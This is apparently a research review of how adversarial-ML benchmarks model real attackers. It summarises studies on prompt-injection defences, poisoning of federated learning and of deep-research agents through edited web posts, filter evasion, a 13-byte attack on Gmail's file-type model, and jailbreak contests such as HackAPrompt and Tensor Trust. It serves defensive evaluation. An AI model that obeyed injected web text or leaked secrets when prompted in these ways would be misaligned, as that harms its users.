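Most defences that have survived adaptive tests don't rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When an ordinary program checked each reply before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This works for a secret that the program can search for, but few harms are so easy to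 specify.

Other defences control what an agent may do. With CaMeL, for example, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add steps. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The 12 defences that failed in their tests are therefore not a fair sample of all defences. Nasr and colleagues add that designs like CaMeL work only for a limited range of tasks. An assistant that has to act on whatever an incoming email requests can't finish its plan before reading the email.

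Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent, a system that checks each action against a set of permissions. Without it, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. With it, a fixed attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the fixed one, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility. They used one handwritten template against a small model. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45% to 27%.

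A failed attack is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also tries an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never had a partial success to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

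## When is the simulated attacker stronger than the real one?

A robustness test can also make the attacker too strong. In research on federated learning, the attacker usually controls a large share of the participants. The leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of devices were corrupt, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calculated that corrupting 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones.

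At an estimated $25 each, 250 million cheap phones would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app, but would then have to evade antivirus checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the keyboard. Anyone with that much access could make money faster by stealing logins. An insider who could corrupt a tenth of the phones would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

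### Realistic attackers for a billion phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they corrupt data or updates, whether they can see the shared model, and whether they attack once or continually, and considered only two of the eight combinations realistic. One is a data poisoner who changes the examples on some phones once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other is a model poisoner who breaks into the phones' software, sees the shared model whenever the server picks one of those phones, and sends a new false update each time.

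The four researchers estimate that a data poisoner controls at most 0.1% of devices and a model poisoner at most 0.01%, because breaking into a phone is harder than feeding it bad data. Both limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, not from a count of corrupted phones. Two of the researchers worked at Google, so they knew how such systems run, but Google also had an interest in a reassuring answer.

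These are the accuracies they report for plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Corrupted updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are doubtful. A later part of the paper gives a baseline of 82.3% and losses of about 5 points from poisoned data and 2 from corrupted updates, so the two sets of figures differ even on which attack does more damage. But the model still learns in both, whereas earlier papers had claimed that a single corrupt participant could prevent learning under plain averaging.

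The attacks did so little because the server asks only a few phones for updates in each round. If it picks n phones at random and a share M of all phones is corrupt, the chance of picking at least one corrupt phone is

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

The experiments picked at most 50 phones per round. With 50 phones, about one round in 200 includes a corrupt phone when M is 0.01%, while practically every round does when M is 25%.

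But a production system may pick up to 5,000 phones per round, according to the same paper. The chance of including at least one model poisoner is then 39%, and one is enough to ruin a plain average because nothing limits the size of a false update. Shejwalkar and colleagues also scored each model by the highest accuracy it reached at any point in training, so a model ruined by the attacker halfway through would keep its earlier score. These results therefore don't show that plain averaging is safe.

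The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit, so no single phone can move the model far. At the realistic shares, norm-bounding, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean each kept the loss within one percentage point on all three tasks. In a run of 5,000 rounds, 0.1% of the phones sent corrupted updates, ten times the supposed maximum. The model lost less than 5 points with norm-bounding and nothing with the other two rules. But Multi-Krum has to compare every update with every other, which takes a lot of computation with thousands of phones.

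A company can also limit how much data each phone contributes. In the main tests, each corrupt phone trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest phone had about 20 handwriting samples or 50 photographs. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that a sensible limit made data poisoning almost harmless, although with plain averaging, how much it helped depended on the dataset.

All of this concerns attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors such as those that Souly and colleagues planted with only 250 documents. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the company can keep out fake participants. That may be reasonable for an app that can check which phone it is running on, but chatbot accounts are often free. Even a small drop in overall accuracy can matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a competitor could profit from reducing a rival's accuracy from 85% to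 around 80%, and that the rival might never notice because it has no clean model for comparison.

### Old tricks against phishing filters

Most research on evasion has the attacker compute gradients, which means working out how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

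A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about 9,000 phishing pages and left them for human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

This sample could have missed the best attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which blocks a page if it is confident that the page imitates a known brand, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to experts. A phisher who computed gradients would aim for low confidence, and a page that achieved it would never reach the experts.

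Crude pages can still do harm. Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from a security company were "poorly crafted", and most people recognised some of them easily. But the better ones deceived most of the 126 participants, including IT experts. The participants did not know that the study was about phishing. A benchmark that counts every page getting past the filter as a success would treat crude and better-made pages alike.

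Real filters also have more parts than the single model that researchers usually attack. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues explain that the first layers stop attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's verdict takes time, so a spammer may not learn which message set it off, whereas the automated searches in the previous section depended on getting an answer to every attempt.

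Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, or attempts against the model. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal whose pages will be blocklisted within a day might well prefer the faster method.

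### Doctored pictures

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about four million images from two Chinese social media sites and found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements that real attackers had altered to evade image filters. The attackers had added visual noise to 49% of the advertisements, covered parts of 35%, rotated 25% and blurred 19%, often combining several methods.

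Of the images altered with these methods, 35.6% got past all four detectors the researchers tried, including Google's and Baidu's. This figure overstates how often the detectors fail in general, because the study kept only images that had fooled at least one of them.

Researchers who simulate attacks on image classifiers usually allow only changes that a person would hardly notice. The advertisers didn't need to be so careful, because customers will tolerate some noise if they can make out the picture. The usual simulated attacker is stronger than the advertisers in that it can compute gradients, but weaker in that it can't rotate the picture by 45 degrees. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, rotating images by 45 degrees made them much harder to detect, while rotating them by 90 degrees made little difference.

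Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with almost invisible changes that had passed all four detectors, and found none. They tested their search tool on 200 such images made with a gradient method, and it found 196. This is better evidence than a search of incident reports, but the search would have missed an image that an advertiser had tuned to beat only one site's detector if any of the other three detectors caught it. The study also covered only two sites in one country in 2018. A smaller check of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six altered advertisements.

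### Access that outsiders don't have

Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that outsiders could generally either query a company's model and see its answers or do neither. They also found that research on evasion and on copying models assumes attackers can make too many queries. But the basic conditions for all six types of attack they covered exist in practice, and they warn that some attacks need few queries. Many attacks in the 12-defence study of language models also needed few.

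A survey about access can't show how often people use that access. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, and asked them about their own projects. An employee may know who is allowed to change the training data but not who has managed to change it.

Real attackers more clearly lack access when the target is a network intrusion detector. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an outsider cannot see the detector's verdicts or learn from them. The intruder also has to change real network traffic rather than the numbers the model computes from it, and the altered traffic must still do its damage. In their experiments, regularly retraining the detector on recent data could weaken attacks even when that data contained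 no examples of them.

Yet the same two researchers give their simulated attacker complete access in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). They call this "intentionally generous to the attacker" and reason that a detector that survives this attacker will do even better against a real one. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that networks with fewer layers and inputs were harder to fool.

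Their reasoning is sound if the simulated attacker can do everything the real one can. But an intruder who uses a stolen password may produce normal-looking traffic without computing anything. A test that allows only small changes to hostile traffic would not cover this method, however much the simulated attacker knows.

### Why sophisticated attacks might be missing

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove real attackers never use gradients. A phishing page carries no record of how it was designed, and an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Sophisticated attacks may already be happening undetected, in which case a benchmark that leaves them out is too easy.

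The more popular explanation for the lack of sophisticated attacks is that attackers have easier options. A phisher who can beat a filter by blurring a logo has no reason to study the model behind it. If this is right, sophisticated attacks are rare because current filters are weak, and a filter that stops the simpler tricks may lead attackers to use more sophisticated ones. The value of the target matters too. Few people would spend weeks getting one advertisement onto a forum, but they might do so to get malware into a bank.

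A company can't tell which of these explanations applies to it from an incident log that shows no advanced attacks. It can still save money by dealing with common attacks first, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. But it should not assume that attackers who haven't used advanced attacks against its current filter won't use them against a new one.

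### A strong attack on Gmail's malware filter

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing gradients can be a practical way to attack a deployed system, Gmail's malware scanning. Gmail scans attachments in stages. A fast check looks for known malware, then a model called Magika helps to identify the file type, and a specialised scanner for that type examines the file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the scanner that detects malicious PDFs may never examine it.

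Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model is often generous, but it was accurate for Magika because Google had published the model and Gmail was using the same version. An attacker could therefore compute gradients on their own copy without sending Gmail any test messages. Changing 13 bytes of a file was enough to make Magika misclassify it in 90% of cases.

Most of the experiments measured whether the attack fooled Magika, not whether malware reached an inbox. The researchers demonstrated delivery to an inbox as a proof of concept, with Gmail's permission and without sending malware to anyone else. They also assumed that the attacker had a new malicious file that the first check would not recognise. So the study shows that the attack was feasible, but the 90% is not the share of malicious emails that would have got through.

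They then developed a defence, which Google deployed. Against the new version, a well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. They said they wanted to make the attack difficult enough that Magika was no longer the weakest link, a more modest goal than stopping every possible attack. No criminal was known to have used this route, so a test limited to known criminal methods would have missed it.

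### Poisoned web pages

Outside the laboratory, people also manipulate the pages that AI systems read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI agents that search the web and write cited reports. For many topics, the agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can edit or comment on. An attacker can find these pages with an ordinary search engine and add a sentence recommending a product.

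The researchers intercepted search results on their way to three open-source agents, instead of posting anything themselves, and inserted about 13 words promoting something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. When an agent received the altered result, its report named the invented product or business 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the agent. Across all runs, including those in which the altered page never came up, reports named it 22% to 37% of the time. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a nonexistent compound.

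After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements reported that people were already attempting such attacks on their pages, and changed their rules in response. These real attackers need no more skill than it takes to write a forum post. Nobody measured whether their posts changed any AI system's answers. Moderators may have deleted some posts before a search engine indexed them. The simulation left out both moderation and the delay before new text appears in search results.

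In an older case, one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and the hoax went unnoticed for over a decade before people discovered it in 2022. The editor needed patience and a convincing style. The articles fooled human readers, but the case doesn't show how an AI system would have responded to them.

Preparing for a more technical attacker can lead to the wrong defence here. Some filters discard text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. These filters help against passages assembled by gradient search, which tend to be garbled. But Zhang and colleagues' promotional sentences made the poisoned text slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so such a filter would tend to discard ordinary posts and keep the poisoned ones.

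### Does AI make adaptation cheap?

Yuan and colleagues' images date from 2018 and Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages from July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Attackers then had to write their own tools or pay someone who could. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote on their conference poster, the main effort goes into "the engineering part", which means building a program that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious common marks. Computing the attack itself takes little effort by comparison. An AI agent can now write and revise that kind of program.

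Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can also do the adapting, since Kurakin and colleagues' successful attacker consisted of AI agents. Their study measured what a well-funded laboratory's agents could do, but not what the same result would cost a criminal. Poisoning web pages already took little skill, and AI mainly makes it easier to write many believable posts.

An example with invented numbers shows who would change behaviour first. A phisher has 100 pages and earns $20 from each one that gets past a filter. A simple trick gets 30 pages through, and an attack tailored to the filter gets 90 through. The tailored attack brings in an extra

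(90 − 30) × $20 = $1,200

If the tailored trick costs $10,000 to develop, the small phisher will stick with the simple one. If an AI agent can develop it for $500, the phisher will switch. A gang with 1,000 pages would earn an extra $12,000 by switching, so it had reason to adapt even at the old price. Cheaper tools therefore mostly add small operators to the attackers who adapt. A better filter also gives attackers more reason to adapt. If it cuts the simple trick's successes from 30 pages to 5 but still misses 90 tailored pages, the small phisher's extra income from switching rises from $1,200 to $1,700.

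## How can a simulated attacker population be tested and improved?

The comparisons so far were all made after the fact. In a stricter test, a company would write down its forecasts before the attackers arrived. None of the studies discussed here has carried out the design proposed below in full.

### A test of prediction

Suppose a company has five filters for its users' ratings and a set of scripted trolls. It could proceed like this:

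1. Before launch, it fixes the scripts and records three forecasts: how many users will lie and in what way, how much damage they will do under each filter, and how the filters will rank. Each number needs a range, such as "2% to 6% of ratings will be false".
2. It assigns users to the five filters at random and trains a separate copy of the chatbot for each group, so that poisoners in one group can't damage another group's model.
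3. Independent raters judge a random sample of the rated replies in every group. The filters' own verdicts won't do, because a filter that misses every liar reports no lies.
4. After a period set in advance, the company checks the forecasts of behaviour, damage and ranking separately. It measures damage against a copy trained on the same number of checked ratings.
5. It repeats the comparison some months later, when users have had time to learn how their filter behaves.

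The scripts should also have to beat a lazy forecast, such as "next month's attackers will be like last month's".

It is cheaper to record one group's ratings and replay them through all five filters. But the people in the recording were responding to the filter they had, so a replay doesn't show how they would have responded to the other four. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break in both the live contest and the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest to break in the live contest, but in the replay 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% and 51% against two other models.

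*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It studies a free online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Using recorded attempts, the paper estimates that locking players out after three blocked prompts would stop 75% of the attacks that had got past every other defence. But the recorded players faced no lockout, and some would have been more careful or started a new session if they had.

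### Splitting the data by time and by user

A company that builds its simulated attackers from old logs has to test them on different data, and a random split doesn't keep the two apart. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters for programs that detect malicious Android apps. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and retested two well-known detectors. These are the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

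| How they split the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. A random split nearly always puts some members of a family in the training data, so the detector is trained on apps very similar to those in the test. After launch, it has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

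Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules. All the training data must be older than the test data. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware. When they made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the scores on the later apps were 0.94 and 0.96, which hid the collapse. A detector that called every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test, but 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malicious.

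The rules also changed the ranking. MaMaDroid had the best published score but came last under all three rules, behind Drebin and a deep-learning detector that scored 0.64. Drebin was ahead of the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the better choice between the two depends on how long a company will go without retraining. Even with retraining, detectors may perform inconsistently over time, according to an extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024).

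Attack logs have their own version of the family problem. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. One person's 63 variations on a single idea worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a random split put 50 of these in the training data and 13 in the test data, a filter could pass the test by memorising that person's template. All of a person's attacks should therefore go on the same side of the split, although Pendlebury and colleagues did not split their data by author.

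Splitting by user alone isn't enough, because attackers copy each other. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players break into one another's accounts at an imaginary bank. Players studied and reused the attacks that had worked on their own accounts, and one trick spread among players a few weeks into the game. Someone who joined that week might have sent an attack that was already in the training data. The safest test set contains only people who first appear after the cut-off date. The *Tensor Trust* data include player numbers and times, so researchers could build such a test now. They should score attackers who return after the cut-off separately, since those people will attack a deployed filter too.

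### How much a small comparison proves

A correct ranking is stronger evidence the more defences it covers. With n defences there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). One of them matches the forecast exactly, and n − 1 differ from it by a single swap of neighbours. The chance that a random order comes this close is

n / n! = 1 / (n − 1)!

| Defences | Possible orders | Chance of an exact match | Chance of a match or one neighbouring swap |
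|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 4% | 17% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 4% |

With five defences, 5 of the 120 possible orders are close enough, which gives the 4%. Fewer than five defences provide little evidence unless the match is exact.

Even these odds make the benchmark look better than it should, because they assume that every order was equally likely beforehand. If one of the five "defences" is to do nothing, anyone could guess that it will come last, so the benchmark has only four left to rank. Five versions of one method are also a weaker test than five unrelated methods.

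The real ranking has to be reliable too, and that takes a lot of attackers. Suppose that 10% of attackers beat one filter and 15% beat another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each filter needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 attackers

If one user in a hundred attacks, that means 68,000 users per filter, or 340,000 for all five. A large chatbot company could manage this easily, but most university researchers could not.

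### Contests, games, bounties and decoys

Researchers who lack a large deployment can invite people to attack their system. The attacks they collect can also serve as the human examples that language models need to learn to imitate attackers.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to make language models ignore their instructions and print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by leaking private data. Honeypots are decoy systems that attract attackers without inviting them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four fake servers that appeared to run Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computers.

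| Source | Who took part | Reward | Feedback | Size and main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries | Shares of $37,500, with more points for short prompts and hard challenges | The model's reply and a live leaderboard | Over 600,000 prompts; people solved nine of the ten challenges within days |
| Tensor Trust | Players of an online game | Game money | The model's reply, but not the defence | 126,808 attacks; popular methods changed within weeks |
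| Gandalf trial | 15,448 players | Access to the next level | The reply or a refusal, and a hint about the defence | 279,675 prompts; 3% to 6% of those who reached the hardest level beat it |
| Agent contest | Almost 2,000 people, many of them experts | Shares of $171,800 for the number and speed of successes and for being first | Results in real time | 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 successes; all 22 models failed |
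| Decoy servers | 2,793 internet addresses | Nothing from the researchers | Canned replies | 290,887 requests, mostly automated scans |

Prizes influence what people attack. In HackAPrompt, GPT-3 received only 10% of the prompts that people tried out, although Schulhoff and colleagues had expected it to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. They had doubled the points for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for a third model, FlanT5-XXL. The scoring also penalised long prompts, and Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge in their contest. Criminals choose targets for their value and seldom care how long a prompt is.

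In HackAPrompt, about 8% of the prompts in the practice area worked, compared with 83% of formal submissions, because people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked. The submissions are a good source of strong attacks, but using them to estimate how often an attempt succeeds would overstate the rate by a factor of ten.

In *Tensor Trust*, some of the best players soon began reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts, as a thief probably would. Toyer and colleagues wanted more varied attacks, so they restricted what players could send to lower-ranked accounts, for instance by banning vowels. This made the dataset more useful for finding weaknesses, but probably less like the attacks real criminals would use.

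Gandalf's players may be the closest to a chatbot's bored users, as they attack for fun and can leave whenever they like. Unlike trolls, though, they are invited to attack, have a clear goal and have no account to lose. Only people who had beaten the earlier levels reached the hardest one, so its low success rate applies to a fairly skilled group. Most usefully, Pfister and colleagues assigned defences at random and counted success per player's session on a level, rather than per prompt. They also measured the effect on honest users separately, and found that instructions telling the model to guard the password made its ordinary answers shorter even when it refused nothing.

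Entrants in the agent contest had expert skills and quick feedback, which many real attackers lack. In the follow-up contest, Dziemian and colleagues showed attackers the whole conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. They call the success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its real product. It usually pays only the first person to report each flaw, so hunters look for new flaws and stop once they can demonstrate one, but a criminal with a working method has good reason to repeat it. Bounty reports also leave out failed attempts. They can therefore add to a list of attack types, but they can't be used to estimate success rates or the mix of attackers.

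Visitors to a decoy have their own motives, which makes them the least artificial group here. Elzer and colleagues recorded some visitors trying to install cryptocurrency-mining software or extract information from the model. The typical address sent two or three requests, while one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. A script with one fixed level of effort would resemble neither. But addresses don't necessarily correspond to individual people, and some of the scanners may have been researchers. The decoys had no model behind them, and even the more elaborate ones could do little besides repeat a phrase or do simple sums, so the recordings show little about what an attacker would do after getting in. The decoys also had no honest users, so they can't be used to estimate what share of a normal service's users are hostile.

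A simulated population could combine these sources, taking its methods from contests, its persistence from games and decoys, and the share of each type of attacker from a company's own logs. No one has tested whether this combination would predict attacks better than today's scripts.

### Proving a limit on the damage

A company can also prove a limit on what any attacker could do, instead of trying to predict attackers. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) do this in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* for models that keep learning from new data. Their attacker watches the model after every update and chooses the next false data point based on what it sees. They assume that each incoming point is false with a fixed probability ε, and that false points must stay within set bounds.

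Let m be the current state of the model, z the false point the attacker would send, and m′ the state after the next update. The long-run average damage is then at most

the maximum, over all m and z, of: damage(m) + E[λ(m′)] − λ(m)

where E means the expected value and λ is any function of the model's state that the defender cares to choose. The proof works because changes in λ cancel out over time. Over a million updates they add up to the last value of λ minus the first, which is negligible after dividing by a million. The average damage therefore equals the average of the whole expression, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

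A running average of star ratings makes a simple example. Each new rating z changes the average m to m′ = (1 − η)m + ηz, where η is a small step size. Honest ratings average μ, no false rating can be more than r above μ, and the damage is m − μ. With λ(m) = m/η, everything except ε(z − μ) cancels, so

average damage ≤ ε × r

If 5% of ratings are false and each can be at most two stars too high, the attacker can raise the long-run average by at most 0.1 stars, regardless of when the false ratings are submitted.

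Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. They tested the classifiers on images with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, and also applied the method to a simple reward model for chatbot replies. They left deep learning, which makes up most of a modern chatbot, to future work.

It is unclear how loose the limit is. In the image tests, label flipping and two stronger attacks always did less damage than the limit allowed, but Bose and colleagues show the gap only in charts, not as a number. The gap may exist partly because a better attack was possible and partly because they simplified the mathematics in ways that can only raise the limit. The true worst case, W(d), lies between the damage done by the strongest attack found and the proven limit, so a narrow gap would give a close estimate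 of W(d).

The limit also depends on ε, which the company has to estimate. Treating ε as fixed excludes the case where an attacker opens a thousand accounts in one night.

### What a benchmark should report

Most of the following steps would take benchmark makers little effort. Nobody has tested whether they would improve forecasts, but they would let readers adapt the results to their own situation.

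Benchmarks should report results for each attacker type, because a single average hides cases such as gaslight trolls, against whom SafetyMix's best filter did worse than no filter. They should also report results for different groups of honest users. Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each participant and each class of data, and found that only 4% of the 50 papers they reviewed gave results for individual participants.

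A benchmark should report scores across a range of attacker mixes and mark the mix at which a different defence becomes the best. In the 2025 agent contest, direct attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time. The overall success rate would be about 8% if a tenth of the attacks were indirect and 25% if nine-tenths were.

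A report on an adaptive test should state how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback it received after each one, and how the same attacker performed against an undefended system.

**The threat model.** In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) suggest asking what an attack would require in a real system, whether those requirements point to a bigger security failure, and whether ordinary security measures already deal with it. They apply these questions to a published attack in which a nurse or doctor evades a program that looks for improper access to patients' records. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker knows 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. Anyone who could see the rest would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass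 the program.

Benchmark makers could label each scripted behaviour as observed in a deployment, observed in a contest or invented, with a date and a source. The entry for SafetyMix's ordinary troll would have to mention that BlenderBot 3's hostile users, as a group, flipped far fewer than 80% of their ratings.
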